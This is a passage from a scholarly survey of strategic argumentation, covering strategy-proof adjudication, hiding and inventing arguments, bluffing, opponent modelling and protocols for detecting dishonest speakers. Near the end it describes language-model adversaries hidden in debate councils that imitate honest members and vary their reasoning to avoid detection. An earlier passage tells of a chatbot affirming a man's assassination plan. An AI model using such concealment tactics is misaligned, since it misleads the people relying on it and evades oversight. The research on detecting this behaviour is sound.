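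Full disclosure can be a dominant strategy even for a player who does not meet this condition. Rahwan and colleagues show this by giving the first player a fifth argument, which attacks argument 3. Suppose the householder can also say that an inspector found the pipe in good order a week before it burst. Nothing attacks this argument, so it defeats the charge of neglect whether or not the plumber's story is defeated. The argument about the key still indirectly attacks her claim, but she no longer gains by hiding it.

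The condition is stricter for players who want as many of their arguments accepted as possible. Rahwan and Larson prove that the grounded rule is strategy-proof for them if no player has an argument that directly or indirectly attacks another of that player's arguments. In their example, argument 3 attacks two of the first player's arguments instead of one. If she discloses all her arguments, the judge accepts only one of them, argument 1, but if she hides argument 1, he accepts the other two.

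Rahwan and Larson also claim the converse, that the rule is never strategy-proof when a player has two such arguments. Their proof considers only this one example, and the four-argument chain is an exception. In that chain, the householder gets one argument accepted whether she discloses everything or hides the key, so a player who cares only about how many of her arguments are accepted gains nothing by hiding it.

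Preferences also matter in a related problem, where the players all know the same arguments and each reports which ones she accepts. A rule merges these reports into a group verdict, and a player can lie about her own judgement. *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)* (2016) proves that one cautious merging rule is strategy-proof under some ways of comparing the group's verdict with a player's own view, but not under others.

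### Invented arguments and the verifier

Rahwan and Larson assume an external verifier to keep players from making up arguments. The verifier can check whether a player is in a position to make the argument she submits, and it expels anyone caught inventing one. They compare this to a court that discredits all the evidence of a witness who commits perjury. Rahwan and colleagues add that courts normally discard arguments with no plausible evidence behind them, such as a defendant's claim that aliens had abducted him at the time of the crime. An argument that passes this check can still fail, because the verifier checks only whether it has some basis.

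Rahwan and colleagues then examine what happens without the verifier. They define lying as submitting an argument the player does not have. This definition covers more than asserting a conclusion she believes to be false, and it includes much of what Caminada calls bullshit.

The only change to the exact condition is that S can now be any set of possible arguments, because a player can submit arguments she doesn't have. The rule is strategy-proof if and only if f ∉ GE(K ∪ O) implies f ∉ GE(S ∪ O) for every such S. The simpler condition still requires that no player have an argument that directly or indirectly attacks her focal argument, and it now also requires that no argument she lacks directly or indirectly defend it.

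Hiding removes arguments from the record, so it can help a player only if one of her own arguments hurts her. Inventing adds arguments, so it can help her if her set lacks a useful one. The proof starts with a player who has lost after full disclosure. Some attacker of her focal argument has survived, and it cannot be one of hers, so it stays on the record whatever she submits. She could defeat it only with a defender of her focal argument, but she has already submitted every possible defender.

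In the insurance claim, the insurer is the one with a reason to lie in this sense. If the householder hides argument 1, that she was abroad with the only key, the insurer loses by being honest. It wins if it also submits argument 1, pretending to know it, because the argument defeats the plumber's story. The added condition fails because argument 1 defends the insurer's focal argument and the insurer does not have it. The invention happens to be true, and it restores the verdict that full disclosure would have produced.

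The added condition is very hard to meet. The burglary trial satisfies it if the charge, the alibi and the night train are the only possible arguments. It fails if someone could also argue that the railway had cancelled the train that evening, because this would rescue the alibi and the defence would gain by asserting it without grounds. In almost any real dispute, each side can think of a claim that would help its case but for which it has no evidence. In practice, therefore, the verifier is what prevents invention, and the result about lying adds little protection.

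The verifier cannot detect hiding in the same way, because checking the submitted arguments does not reveal one that nobody submitted. Rahwan and Larson call hiding "a more insidious form of lying" and consider it almost impossible to detect in practice. They give the example of a witness who withholds evidence against the defendant because it would also damage the witness's own character.

### When several verdicts are defensible

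Preferred semantics can produce several verdicts, as it does for Nixon, and a judge who uses it has to choose between them. In 2010 Pan and colleagues asked how this affects the players' incentives. They require that the judge's choice not depend on the names of the players or arguments. No deterministic rule can satisfy this in every case. For example, if two players have one argument each, and the arguments attack each other, only the names distinguish the two sides. The judge therefore draws lots, giving every preferred extension some chance of being chosen.

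The lottery gives players a new reason to hide arguments. In an example by Pan and colleagues, the judge gives each preferred extension the same chance. Seven players have eight arguments, labelled A to H. Player 1 has B and F and wants F accepted, and the others have one argument each. No chain with an odd number of attacks leads from B to F, so player 1 would have no reason to hide B under grounded semantics.

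| Player 1 submits | Preferred extensions | Chance that the judge accepts F |
|---|---|---|
| B and F | {A, B, F, G}, {A, B, E, G}, {A, B, E, H} | 1/3 |
| F only | {A, D, F}, {A, D, E, H} | 1/2 |

In one pattern of attacks that produces these extensions, A attacks C, B attacks D, D attacks G, F attacks H, E and F attack each other, and G and H attack each other. E is F's only attacker, whether or not player 1 reveals B. If player 1 reveals B, it defeats D, and an extension that contains E can also contain either G or H. E therefore appears in two extensions and F in only one. If player 1 hides B, D is accepted and defeats G. This leaves only one extension with E, so F's chance rises from a third to a half.

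Hiding B reduces the number of extensions containing E that the lottery can pick, but it doesn't weaken the case for E. Pan and colleagues say that player 1 gains under any lottery that ignores names and gives every extension a chance. For the attacks listed here, however, one such lottery removes the gain. The judge could first toss a coin between E and F, then toss another between G and H only if that question remained open. F would then have an even chance whether or not player 1 disclosed B.

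Pan and colleagues find a restrictive condition under which no player gains by hiding arguments in the lottery. None of a player's other arguments may be connected to her focal argument by a chain of attacks, regardless of the direction of each attack. This excludes arguments that defend the focal argument as well as those that count against it, so the guarantee covers only players who have no other relevant arguments.

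Pan and colleagues get better results from rules that refine preferred semantics to produce a single verdict. Under *ideal semantics*, the judge accepts the largest set of arguments that defends itself and is contained in every preferred extension. The simpler conditions from grounded semantics then work again, for both hiding and inventing arguments. They conjecture that the unique verdict explains this. However, the judge again leaves cases like Nixon's undecided.

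### How much the conditions ask of a real dispute

People are tempted to conceal information that hurts their case. The simpler condition for strategy-proofness excludes this situation, so it guarantees honesty mainly among players who have nothing damaging to hide. The exact condition also covers some cases where a player does have something damaging to hide, as in the example of the inspector's report, but there the householder would win even if she disclosed the damaging fact. Governatori and colleagues likewise conclude that honesty is the best policy in this game "only in very restrictive circumstances".

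The condition is more demanding than Rahwan and colleagues make it sound. They describe a player who violates it as contradicting himself, which the other players' arguments then expose. But the householder violates it without contradicting herself, since a pipe can burst while its owner is abroad with the only key. She knows a fact that discredits a witness on her side, and people with good cases often know such facts.

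Her case may even be a good one. If the plumber's story and the insurer's charge of neglect are both false, her silence leads the judge to the right verdict, while full disclosure would lead him to the wrong one. Strategy-proof rules give the judge the verdict that all the available arguments support, but that verdict may be wrong if a decisive argument is missing.

A player also needs to know that she meets the condition. Rahwan and colleagues note that she only has to know that no chain of attacks can lead from one of her arguments to her focal argument, not which arguments the others can present. But the chain may run through arguments she has never heard of. To see that the key matters, the householder would have to foresee both the insurer's charge and the plumber's reply. Pan and colleagues assume that all players know which arguments attack which, but few people in a real dispute have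 that much foresight.

The model also omits the danger that caught the accused who mentioned facility A. Because it treats arguments as indivisible, submitting one never gives an opponent the material for another. Governatori and colleagues also show this danger in a small example from their turn-by-turn game, with arguments built from rules. Everyone knows the facts a, d and f, and the proponent wants to establish b. The players have these rules:

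- Proponent: "if a then b", "if d then c" and "if c then b".
- Opponent: "if c then e" and "if e and f then not b".

The proponent has two arguments for b. If she uses only "if a then b", the opponent cannot establish e, and she wins. If she also argues through c, he can use c to establish e and then "not b". She therefore does better by withholding the argument through c, even though neither of her arguments attacks b. If both players submitted their arguments at the same time, the opponent would not see c in time to use it, but a judge who combined everyone's rules could construct the argument for "not b" on his behalf.

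Disclosing more can also be the better choice, so a general policy of saying as little as possible would fail too. In a second version by Governatori and colleagues, the proponent has "if a then b" and "if d then not c", while the opponent has "if f then c" and "if d and c then not b". If the proponent plays only her first rule, the opponent establishes c and uses it against her. If she plays both, she blocks c and wins.

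Still, rules that are not strategy-proof may do little harm in a particular dispute. Strategy-proofness requires full disclosure to be a player's best choice whatever the other players do, even if they have no reason to do it. Suppose the insurer also knows about the key. It has a reason to say so, because this defends its own argument, and the householder then gains nothing by keeping quiet. Hiding a damaging argument helps a player only if nobody else is able and willing to present it.

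### Whether hiding is dishonest

Rahwan and colleagues treat hiding arguments as strategic manipulation, and Takahashi and Yokohama treat it as deception. Governatori and colleagues reply that calling this dishonest "seems harsh" when players have incomplete knowledge. A player cannot know which arguments stand in the omniscient framework, which contains everyone's arguments. A defence lawyer who knows about the night train may think that it refutes the alibi, but someone else may know that the train never ran. Governatori and colleagues add that their subject is strategic arguing, where hiding arguments is acceptable. They do not accept introducing arguments a player doesn't have, and they expect the adjudicator to reject such arguments.

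The reply fails against Takahashi and Yokohama's test, which depends only on whether the argument is "in" under the speaker's own framework. The lawyer who asserts the alibi fails that test whatever anyone else knows. She knows what she thinks now, even if she cannot be sure how the dispute would end with every argument presented. The reply would succeed against a definition that judged honesty by how all the arguments finally turn out, because no player could knowingly comply with it.

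Incomplete knowledge is a better excuse when the speaker's own framework leaves the matter undecided. Suppose the lawyer has two witnesses who contradict each other and no reason to prefer either. If she presented only the helpful witness, Takahashi and Yokohama would still class her as dishonest, because that witness's argument is not "in" (accepted) in her framework. But she doesn't reject what the witness says, and she may reasonably think the other side should find its own witnesses.

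In the insurance claim, whether the householder counts as honest depends on how much she knows. Suppose she knows only her own two arguments. Neither attacks the other, so her claim is accepted in her own framework, and she makes it honestly by Takahashi and Yokohama's test. She may have left out the key because it seemed irrelevant. For Rahwan and colleagues, she has still failed to disclose an argument, and the judge reaches the same verdict as if she had hidden it deliberately.

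If she has heard the insurer and the plumber, all four arguments are in her framework and her claim is out, so making it is dishonest on Takahashi and Yokohama's test. A householder who hides the key in order to protect the plumber's story must at least suspect that the key would undermine it, so she cannot plead ignorance. The excuse that Governatori and colleagues offer is therefore weakest when the hiding is deliberate.

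*Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) also includes intention in its definition of manipulation. The hearer's belief must change, and the speaker must intend the change and conceal something. Manipulation in this sense need not involve a lie. The householder who thought the key irrelevant would not be a manipulator, because she did not intend to mislead anyone.

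Brännström and colleagues use "concealment" in an unusual sense, in which the speaker presents the argument but the hearer misses its direct bearing on the issue, even though he accepts each step that connects the two. They illustrate this with a chatbot's conversation with a man who was later sentenced to nine years for attempting to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. When he said he thought his purpose was to kill her, the chatbot replied that this was very wise. He asked why, and it answered that he was very well trained. In their analysis, this answer removes the man's doubt and so restores his belief that the plan is wise, although he does not see the answer as an argument about the plan. The analysis depends on beliefs and intentions that they attribute to the chatbot and that a transcript does not show.

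Full disclosure can also conflict with sincere assertion. Pan and colleagues point out that a player may have an argument without finding it acceptable. Under the rules of argumentation mechanism design, a truthful player submits such arguments too, because the judge wants all the arguments a player has. In a persuasion dialogue, Takahashi and Yokohama would class the same arguments as dishonest, because the hearer takes an argument as a sign of what the speaker believes. How far silence misleads also depends on what the listener expects. A court doesn't expect the defence to volunteer evidence against its own client, so it can infer little from the defence's silence. When Bob asks his friend Alice which laboratory to join, he has more reason to expect her to tell him if the professor is strict.

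## Bluffing, suspicion and getting caught

The householder who keeps quiet about the key is bluffing. She is betting that the insurer doesn't know about it or won't mention it. Both the decision to bluff and the chance of being caught therefore depend partly on what the opponent knows.

### A bet on what the opponent knows

The bet can be written down. Suppose that a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and that honest play would win with probability h. The bluff fails with probability q, the chance that the opponent has the counterargument and uses it. Failure may also cost the player something beyond the lost dispute, such as her reputation, and we can call that extra cost c. The bluff is then worth (1 − q) − qc, which is more than honest play is worth when

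q < (1 − h) / (1 + c)

If a player would win half the time by being honest, and being caught bluffing would lose her only the dispute, she gains by bluffing when q, the chance of being caught, is below one half. If being caught also carries a penalty equal to the value of a win, q must be below one quarter. If she is certain to lose honestly and there is no extra penalty, any bluff with some chance of success is worth trying. Sakama's prosecutor was in this position when he brought up the broken light.

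*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch 2011) uses "bluffing" in a different sense, classifying announcements by what the speaker believes. She is truthful if she believes what she says, lies if she believes it is false, and bluffs if she is uncertain. Caminada calls this last case bullshit, and it need not involve betting on what the opponent knows. Van Ditmarsch would call a prosecutor truthful if she believes the charge, even if she cannot mention the night train and is betting that the defence will not produce the alibi.

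One of his own examples shows how a lie can also be a bet. Anne and Bill each have a whole number, zero or above, and both know that the numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says that she knows Bill's number, which is a lie, because she can't tell whether he has 1 or 3. If he had 1, he would think that she had 0 or 2, and her lie would make him wrongly conclude that she had 0, because she could know his number only if she had 0. But he has 3, so he knows that she has 2 or 4. She couldn't know his number in either case, so he can tell immediately that she is lying.

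A bluff can also succeed when the opponent has the counterargument but doesn't realize that it attacks the bluff. In *Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games*, Grossi and van der Hoek study games of this kind, where the players are unsure which arguments attack which.

### Modelling the opponent

To estimate q, a player needs an opponent model. *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation* (Rienstra, Thimm and Oren, 2013) describes recursive models, which cover what a player thinks her opponent knows, what she thinks he believes about her knowledge, and so on. She uses her model to predict his reply to each of her possible moves, and chooses the move that leads to the best result.

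A defence lawyer who knows all three arguments in the burglary trial can use such a model to decide whether to present the alibi. The alibi wins if her model of the prosecutor contains only the charge, but if it also contains the night train, the alibi loses and she needs a different defence. Rienstra and colleagues also let her assign probabilities to different versions of the prosecutor and include "virtual" arguments, which she does not know but presumes to exist, to allow for objections she has not thought of. In their tests, players with the richer models did better.

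In *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*, Hadjinikolis, Siantos and colleagues build a model of a player's opponent from the player's earlier dialogues. She can learn from them how likely someone who uses one argument is to know another.

A good model of the opponent also helps a debater choose premises. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) sorts debating strategies by whether the speaker or the opponent believes the premises and the conclusion. For instance, a debater can argue from premises her opponent believes to a conclusion she rejects. To do this, she has to know what he believes, and he will find it hard to dispute her premises.

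A persuader can do worse with a bad model of her opponent than with no model. *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues* (Black and Hunter, 2015) compares three ways for a persuader to decide when to give up. In its dialogues, she states her beliefs one at a time in a fixed order, and after each one the responder honestly indicates whether he is convinced. Her model lists sets of beliefs that he might hold.

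- An *exhaustive* persuader ignores the model and stops only when she has nothing left to say.
- A *basic* persuader adds each of her statements to every set in the list, and stops when no set leaves her any hope of success.
- A *smart* persuader also learns from his replies. If he remains unconvinced, she deletes every set that should have convinced him.

If the list includes the responder's actual beliefs, all three persuaders succeed in exactly the same cases, and the smart one spends less time on hopeless ones. If it doesn't, the smart persuader can give up when she could have won. In one of Black and Hunter's examples, the responder believes a and b, and hearing e would convince him. The persuader thinks that he believes either b and e, or b and d, or only c. She says a. He would have agreed by now if he held either of the first two sets of beliefs, and he hasn't, so she deletes both.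 She has no way to convince someone who believes only c, so she gives up just before she would have said e. The basic persuader, who learns nothing from his reply, goes on to say e and wins.

Black and Hunter assume that both players are honest. Without that assumption, the smart persuader has another weakness, because a responder who pretends to be unconvinced can make her delete the only correct set. She is more exposed to deception than the basic persuader because she pays attention to what the responder tells her.

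The same difficulty arises between players whose models differ in depth. An agent whose nested model stops at some level can be manipulated by one that reasons a level deeper, and it cannot fix this by reasoning harder within its own model. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Rosenschein, Dayan and colleagues (2024) give the shallower agent an anomaly detector, which lets it notice when the other agent's behaviour no longer fits its beliefs, and a separate policy to follow when that happens.

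### Assert, suspect, excuse

Takahashi and Yokohama let the hearer voice a suspicion. Each player in their protocol has two frameworks: her own, and her prediction of the other player's. The dialogue opens with the persuader's claim, and the players then take turns to make one of three moves:

- **Assert.** A player puts forward an argument that attacks something the other has said. She cannot make the same move twice, and she cannot answer a suspicion this way.
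- **Suspect.** A player accuses the other of using an argument while hiding one that attacks it. In his prediction of her framework, the hidden argument must attack what she said and must not be out.
- **Excuse.** The accused player must reply at once with an argument that attacks the one she supposedly hid. The reply may not belong to a cycle of attacks, which could otherwise keep the exchange going forever.

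A player who could either assert or suspect must suspect. After each move, the new argument is added to the hearer's framework and to both players' predictions. A player who needs an excuse and has none loses, and she counts as dishonest under the rules "regardless of whether she actually made a dishonest move". Otherwise the dialogue continues until neither player can assert or suspect anything.

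Takahashi and Yokohama call an argument *dishonest* if it is not "in" under the speaker's own framework, and *suspicious* if it is not "in" under the hearer's prediction of that framework. An argument can be one without being the other because the prediction may leave out much of what the speaker knows.

### The strict professor

Alice, who wants Bob to join the professor's laboratory, tells him that the professor is generous. This time Bob knows that the professor is also strict and that Alice knows this. In his prediction of her framework, the professor's strictness attacks her argument and nothing defends it, so he accuses her of hiding the strictness. Takahashi and Yokohama work out three ways the conversation can continue.

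In the first, Alice is exposed. She replies that the professor isn't strict, because he gave her an excellent grade for a report that was not very good. But they both know that some of his students failed, and Bob accuses her of hiding it. She has no answer. She could have given a good answer to his first accusation by saying that the professor could help Bob's career even though he is strict, but it is now too late, because an excuse must address the latest accusation.

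In the second, she gives the career answer straight away. In Bob's prediction of her framework, this answer defeats the objection about strictness, so her original argument is "in", which clears the suspicion. She may still fail to persuade him, because his own framework may contain other objections.

The third version matches the first until Bob brings up the failures. Alice then replies that they are only a rumour, because the published results show that everyone passed. She knows an argument that defeats this reply. Takahashi and Yokohama don't say what it is, but it could be, for example, that the results were for another course. Bob doesn't think she knows such an argument. In his prediction, her reply therefore defeats his argument about the failures and everything she has said is cleared, so she has deceived him twice without being caught.

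Her four statements cover every combination of the two labels:

| What Alice says | In her own framework | In Bob's prediction when she says it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The professor is generous | in | out | honest but suspicious |
| He isn't strict, given her grade | out | out | dishonest and suspicious |
| He can help Bob's career | in | in | honest and not suspicious |
| The failures are only a rumour | out | in | dishonest but not suspicious |

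In the first version, Alice had an honest line of argument that might have worked, but she lost the dialogue because she tried a dishonest one first.

Showing that Alice is wrong is also different from showing that she is dishonest. If Bob knew that the results were for another course, he could say so as an ordinary counterargument and might remain unpersuaded. But he would have no grounds to accuse her of hiding it, because he wouldn't know that she knew.

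### Why an honest speaker has an answer

Takahashi and Yokohama prove that a speaker who comes under suspicion immediately after an honest move can always reply with an honest excuse. The proof takes three steps:

1. Her argument is in under her own framework, so everything that attacks it there is out.
2. The hearer can only accuse her of hiding an argument that is in his prediction of her framework. Everything in his prediction is also in her actual framework, so she already knows the argument he names, and it is out.
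3. An argument is out only if something that is in attacks it. She can offer that as her excuse, and it is honest because it is in.

If he then suspects the excuse, the same reasoning supplies another one.

The second step assumes that the hearer may underestimate what the speaker knows but never credits her with knowing something she doesn't. Suppose that Alice has never heard that the professor is strict, but Bob wrongly believes that she has. She may have no reply to his accusation, and the rules will then class her as dishonest although she said only what she believed. Takahashi and Yokohama leave such mistaken predictions to later work. These mistakes matter outside the model because people often accuse each other of having known things they did not.

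The proof also overlooks the protocol's rule against cycles. Suppose a speaker's only answer to an objection B is an argument C, and another argument X attacks C. She rejects X because an unattacked argument defeats it, so C is in and would be an honest excuse. But if B also attacks X, the three arguments form a cycle (C attacks B, B attacks X, and X attacks C), and the rule forbids her to use C. The guarantee holds in frameworks without cycles, which include all the examples about the professor.

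### When a dishonest speaker escapes

The speaker who lied about the failures escaped because she had one more reply than Bob had objections. Takahashi and Yokohama generalize this condition to frameworks that form a tree, with the claim at the root, its attackers below it, their attackers below them, and so on. The speaker needs a plan with one reply to each objection the other player could raise. Wherever a line of argument in his prediction ends with an objection she has not answered, the plan must include an answer. If she has such a plan, she can clear the suspicion by following it.

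The condition does not require her to believe any of those answers, so a dishonest speaker can get through a long interrogation as long as she has enough replies. Bob can accuse her of hiding arguments, but only ones he thinks she has. If he had known that she knew which course the results were for, he could have exposed her at the last step.

Players in this protocol can use only arguments from their own frameworks. A speaker who could invent premises, like the one in Sklar and colleagues' model who has a store of falsehoods, could keep producing excuses much more easily.

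### Simulated dialogues

For *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model* (2018), Kokusho and Takahashi implemented the protocol to find out how much dishonesty helps. They used five trees of fewer than 20 arguments each. One player knew the whole tree and the other knew about half of it. Only one player began with a prediction of the other's framework. This gave four types of situation, with 50 cases of each.

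For each case, they ran every possible dialogue and called the persuader dominant if she won at least as many as she lost, so an even split counted in her favour. They repeated this under seven models, which differed in who could be dishonest and when a player could pass. Players who could be dishonest could also make honest moves.

The cleanest comparison is between a model that let the persuader be dishonest and one that required the persuader to be honest. In both, the opponent could be dishonest and both players could pass freely.

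| Type | Who knows the whole tree | Who starts with a prediction | Persuader dominant if she can be dishonest | Persuader dominant if honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | persuader | persuader | 36% | 32% |
| II | opponent | opponent | 40% | 40% |
| III | persuader | opponent | 62% | 60% |
| IV | opponent | persuader | 40% | 40% |

The counts differ by two in Type I (18 cases against 16) and by one in Type III (31 against 30). Over all 200 cases, being free to deceive added three to the persuader's total. Making the opponent honest while the persuader stayed dishonest changed none of the figures.

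The rules on passing made a larger difference. When both players could be dishonest but could pass only if they had no other move, the persuader's share fell from 62% to 50% in Type III and rose from 40% to 64% in Type IV. In the three remaining models, the public record determined the winner and both players could be dishonest throughout, so these models cannot be used to measure how much a player would have lost by being honest.

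Kokusho and Takahashi write in their abstract that dishonest arguments affect the chance of success, but in their analysis they report no significant difference between honesty and dishonesty or between the two passing rules, and they give no statistical test. They also could not explain the results by what the players knew at the start. The persuader did worse in Type I than in Type III, although she knew the whole tree in both and had a prediction of her opponent only in Type I. They attribute this to differences in the opponents' frameworks.

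In two cases, the persuader could sometimes win, but only if she was dishonest. In one of these, when both players could be dishonest, she won 22 dialogues, about 2% of the total. She won them by catching her opponent being dishonest, as her extra arguments gave her more chances to challenge him.

In these simulations, being caught does not reliably show that a player was dishonest. Kokusho and Takahashi noticed that even players who began with no prediction of what their opponents knew sometimes exposed them. When Bob asserts an argument, the rules add it to his prediction of what Alice knows, so he can later accuse her of hiding it. She can therefore lose for concealing an argument that she first heard from Bob after making the claim it attacks.

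The averages are also a poor measure of the value of a well-chosen bluff, because they count every possible dialogue equally, including those in which a player bluffs at the worst moment. A player with a good opponent model would bluff only when q was low, but none of the simulated players chose moves this way. Dishonesty could therefore still be very useful to a skilled player, even though the average differences are small.

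### Contradictions and trust

Conflicts between a speaker's own statements can also reveal dishonesty. *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito, 2019) describes a test by Sakama that looks for them. The test flags an argument as deceptive if a chain with an odd number of attacks connects it to another argument that the same speaker has presented as acceptable, and if she introduced every argument in the chain. A defence lawyer would fail this test if she relied on the friend's alibi and later argued, for some other purpose, that the friend was on the night train.

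Arisaka and colleagues use the party game Mafia to show that the test can err in both directions. Three players remain: a killer, a detective who knows everyone's role, and a civilian who knows only his own. The detective and the civilian must agree to hang the killer. If one of them is hanged instead, the killer wins. The civilian guesses that the detective is the killer. The detective replies that she is the detective and names the real killer, who then claims to be the detective himself and accuses her of being the killer.

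If the civilian now changes his mind and accuses the real killer, his two accusations attack each other, and the test flags him as deceptive even though he has only learned something. The killer passes the test because his two claims are consistent and he will never say in public that he is the killer.

Arisaka and colleagues instead compare what a speaker says with what the hearer thinks the speaker knows. The detective first works out which of the killer's two new claims are acceptable on the public record, and then which are acceptable in her model of his private framework, where the fact that he is the killer overrides any conflicting argument. Both claims are acceptable on the record but neither is acceptable in the model, so she concludes that he is lying. If the two results had overlapped, she could not have been certain.

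The civilian cannot do this, because he knows no facts about the other two. The method improves on the test for contradictions only for hearers who already know something about what the speaker knows and who least need help.

Treating known facts as overriding also blocks one trick. A liar who has to reveal an argument that attacks one of his earlier claims can announce that the claim attacks the argument too. The two then look like rival possibilities, and he appears to have changed his mind just as the civilian did. A hearer who knows which of the two is a fact will reject the invented attack.

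What a player learns about a speaker in one game can affect the next. In this model, each player keeps a numerical trust score for every other player. Detected deception never raises the score and detected honesty never lowers it, but Arisaka and colleagues don't specify how much the score changes. When two speakers contradict each other and the hearer can't use known facts to decide between them, she sides with the one she trusts more.

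Trust adds a penalty for getting caught, which is the c in the inequality above. A player who will need her listeners to believe her again has a reason to be honest even when a single bluff would help her. But the penalty applies only if she is caught, and a player can mislead without risking that. Arisaka and colleagues point out that the killer might do better with a vague reply that exploits the possibility that the detective is bluffing. A killer never knows whether there is a detective in the game, so nobody can show that such a doubt contradicts what he knows, and he keeps his reputation for the next game.

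Trust can also mislead the hearer. If the civilian has caught the detective lying in earlier games but has never caught the killer lying, he is likely to side with the killer, and the detective hangs even though he told the truth.

Being suspicious of everyone is no safer. Ştefan Sarkadi's chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (edited by Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020) summarises models in which a deceiver estimates its chance of success from three things: how much the target trusts it, how confident it is in its model of the target, and how well it communicates. He reports that strongly sceptical agents are prone to "unintended deception", in which a speaker who is not trying to deceive leaves the hearer with a false belief, presumably because a hearer who distrusts the speaker may reject a true statement or infer its opposite.

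*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) applies similar ideas to councils of language models that argue through a fixed set of moves, with adversaries hidden among the members. An adversary must behave like an ordinary member while working against the correct answer. It must challenge any move that supports that answer and concede to any move that supports another answer, even one it did not first propose. It must also vary its reasoning from round to round.

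These instructions make the adversary hard to catch through any single argument, but its moves show a pattern, since it may switch between wrong answers but will never concede to the right one. A member who sincerely believes a wrong answer would also resist the right one, but would have less reason to switch. An observer who doesn't know the right answer would find it harder to tell the adversary from the sincere member.

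### Attacks on a speaker's credibility

In a courtroom or a televised debate, a player may only need to make her opponent look dishonest to whoever is judging, without establishing what he believes. Venant, Asher and Dégremont (2014), in *Credibility and its Attacks*, define credibility without mentioning beliefs. A speaker loses it if someone shows that he committed himself to an absurd or clearly refutable claim, such as one that contradicts what he said earlier, and that he plausibly stood to gain if nobody challenged it. A third party, which they call the jury, judges both points.

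Venant and colleagues count what a speaker implies among the speaker's commitments. In one of their examples, a prosecutor asks a witness named Bronston whether he has ever had an account in a Swiss bank. Bronston answers that his company had one in Zurich for about six months, which suggests, without stating, that he had none himself. They point out that the prosecutor could have asked again whether Bronston personally had ever had an account. If Bronston had then been forced to say yes, his first answer would have looked like an attempt to deceive.

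A test of explicit claims alone would miss this, since the two answers are consistent. An implication is also easier to disown, because the speaker can say he did not mean it. Venant and colleagues therefore expect that a rational speaker who must leave himself open to attack will prefer the statement whose damaging consequences are less direct. The killer in Mafia gains the same advantage by being vague.

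Because the definition leaves beliefs out, honest speakers can lose credibility too. In another of their examples, a lawyer questions a witness about an operation in which a surgeon divided a patient's nerve. After many questions, the lawyer asks whether the surgeon "tore apart" the nerve, and the tired witness says "correct". The opposing lawyer objects. The witness then adds that the nerve was divided but that he would not say "tore apart", and the questioner accuses him of taking a hint from his lawyer. The correction looks coached, even though it may be sincere.

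The person under attack also has to decide how to respond. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (2026) turns strategies that people use against attacks on their character into a dialogue game to study how language models defend themselves. In the surgical case, the witness had few good options. Letting his first answer stand would have committed him to a description he rejected, but correcting it gave the questioner the material for the attack.

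## Private arguments, collusion and audit

A player with private arguments has to decide how many to reveal, and when. In strategic argumentation, the turn-by-turn game of Governatori and colleagues, a player must use each turn to restore the status she wants for the disputed claim. She may add several arguments at once but can't retract any.

### How much to reveal

*Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) introduced the two small sets of rules described earlier. In the first, the proponent wins by withholding an argument through c that her opponent could use against her. In the second, she wins by playing both of her rules.

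These examples compare single moves, and the comparison changes when the game continues. In the second example, a proponent who has played only "if a then b" can still add "if d then not c" on her next turn, after her opponent has replied by establishing c. In the logic of the 2013 paper, an unresolved conflict over c leaves c unestablished, so the opponent's argument fails and the proponent wins. The proponent in the first example can't recover this way, because she can't withdraw the rules that gave her opponent c.

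What a player has to prove also affects how much she must reveal. An abstract example by Governatori and colleagues fits a dispute about whether the accused was at a warehouse. Everyone knows that his car was parked outside, and the prosecutor argues from this that he was there. The defence has two possible replies:

- A neighbour thinks she saw him at home. This is no stronger than the argument from the car, so it leaves the question open.
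- He had lent the car to his brother. This defeats the argument from the car.

The prosecutor privately knows that the brother picked up the accused on the way. She can use this fact only after the defence has mentioned the loan, and it then defeats the argument from the loan.

If the defence must prove that the accused was elsewhere, the neighbour's evidence is too weak, so the defence has to mention the loan. The prosecutor then brings up the lift, and the defence loses. If the defence only needs to stop the prosecutor from proving her claim, the neighbour's evidence is enough, and the defence can keep the loan private.

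### Why finding a move is hard

The 2013 paper proved that, for one rule-based logic, it is NP-complete to decide whether any selection of private arguments restores the desired status. A fast method for solving this problem would therefore give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Governatori and colleagues extended the result to related logics and to a standard system of structured arguments under grounded semantics.

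The proof that finding a selection is hard turns a known hard puzzle, 3SAT, into a game. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The solver must make each variable true or false so that every condition holds.

In the game, for each variable x, the player has one private rule that asserts x and another that asserts "not x". Public rules establish a condition when any of its three parts holds, and establish the disputed claim when all the conditions hold. If she plays both x and "not x", they cancel out, so she has to choose. A selection that wins her the turn therefore solves the puzzle, and every solution gives such a selection.

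It is hard to find a selection of arguments that restores a player's focal argument, because her own arguments can interfere with each other. Under grounded semantics, the search is easy for a proponent who meets Rahwan and colleagues' simpler condition that none of her arguments directly or indirectly attacks her focal argument. In that case, if any selection restores the focal argument, playing all her arguments also restores it.

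Restricting players to adding facts doesn't make the problem easier. This restriction fits the case Governatori and colleagues have in mind, where a company and a regulator argue about whether the company has broken fixed, public regulations. Any game with private rules can be converted to this form by making each private rule public and adding to it a premise that only the rule's original owner can supply. An opponent model can help a player find promising moves, but it doesn't make the worst case easier.

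### Disclosure with other costs

In strategic argumentation, revealing an argument matters only if it affects who wins. *Arguing with Confidential Information* (Oren, Norman and Preece, 2006) also penalises disclosure itself. The agent gets a payoff for winning, drawing or losing, minus a penalty that depends on what is public afterwards. At each turn it makes the move with the highest net payoff.

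In their example, a government wants to show that a site has weapons of mass destruction. A win is worth 100, a draw 50 and a loss nothing. The government has a satellite photograph that would prove its case, but revealing what its satellites can see would cost 100. The dialogue goes as follows:

1. The government cites news reports, which cost nothing to mention.
2. The other side denies the reports.
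3. The government says that the site has factories and chemicals for making weapons. Revealing the chemicals costs 30.
4. The other side replies that, because of sanctions, the factories use the chemicals to make medicine. With both chemicals and medicine on the record, the cost rises to 50.
5. The government reveals that smuggling takes place, which costs another 30 and defeats the claim about medicine.

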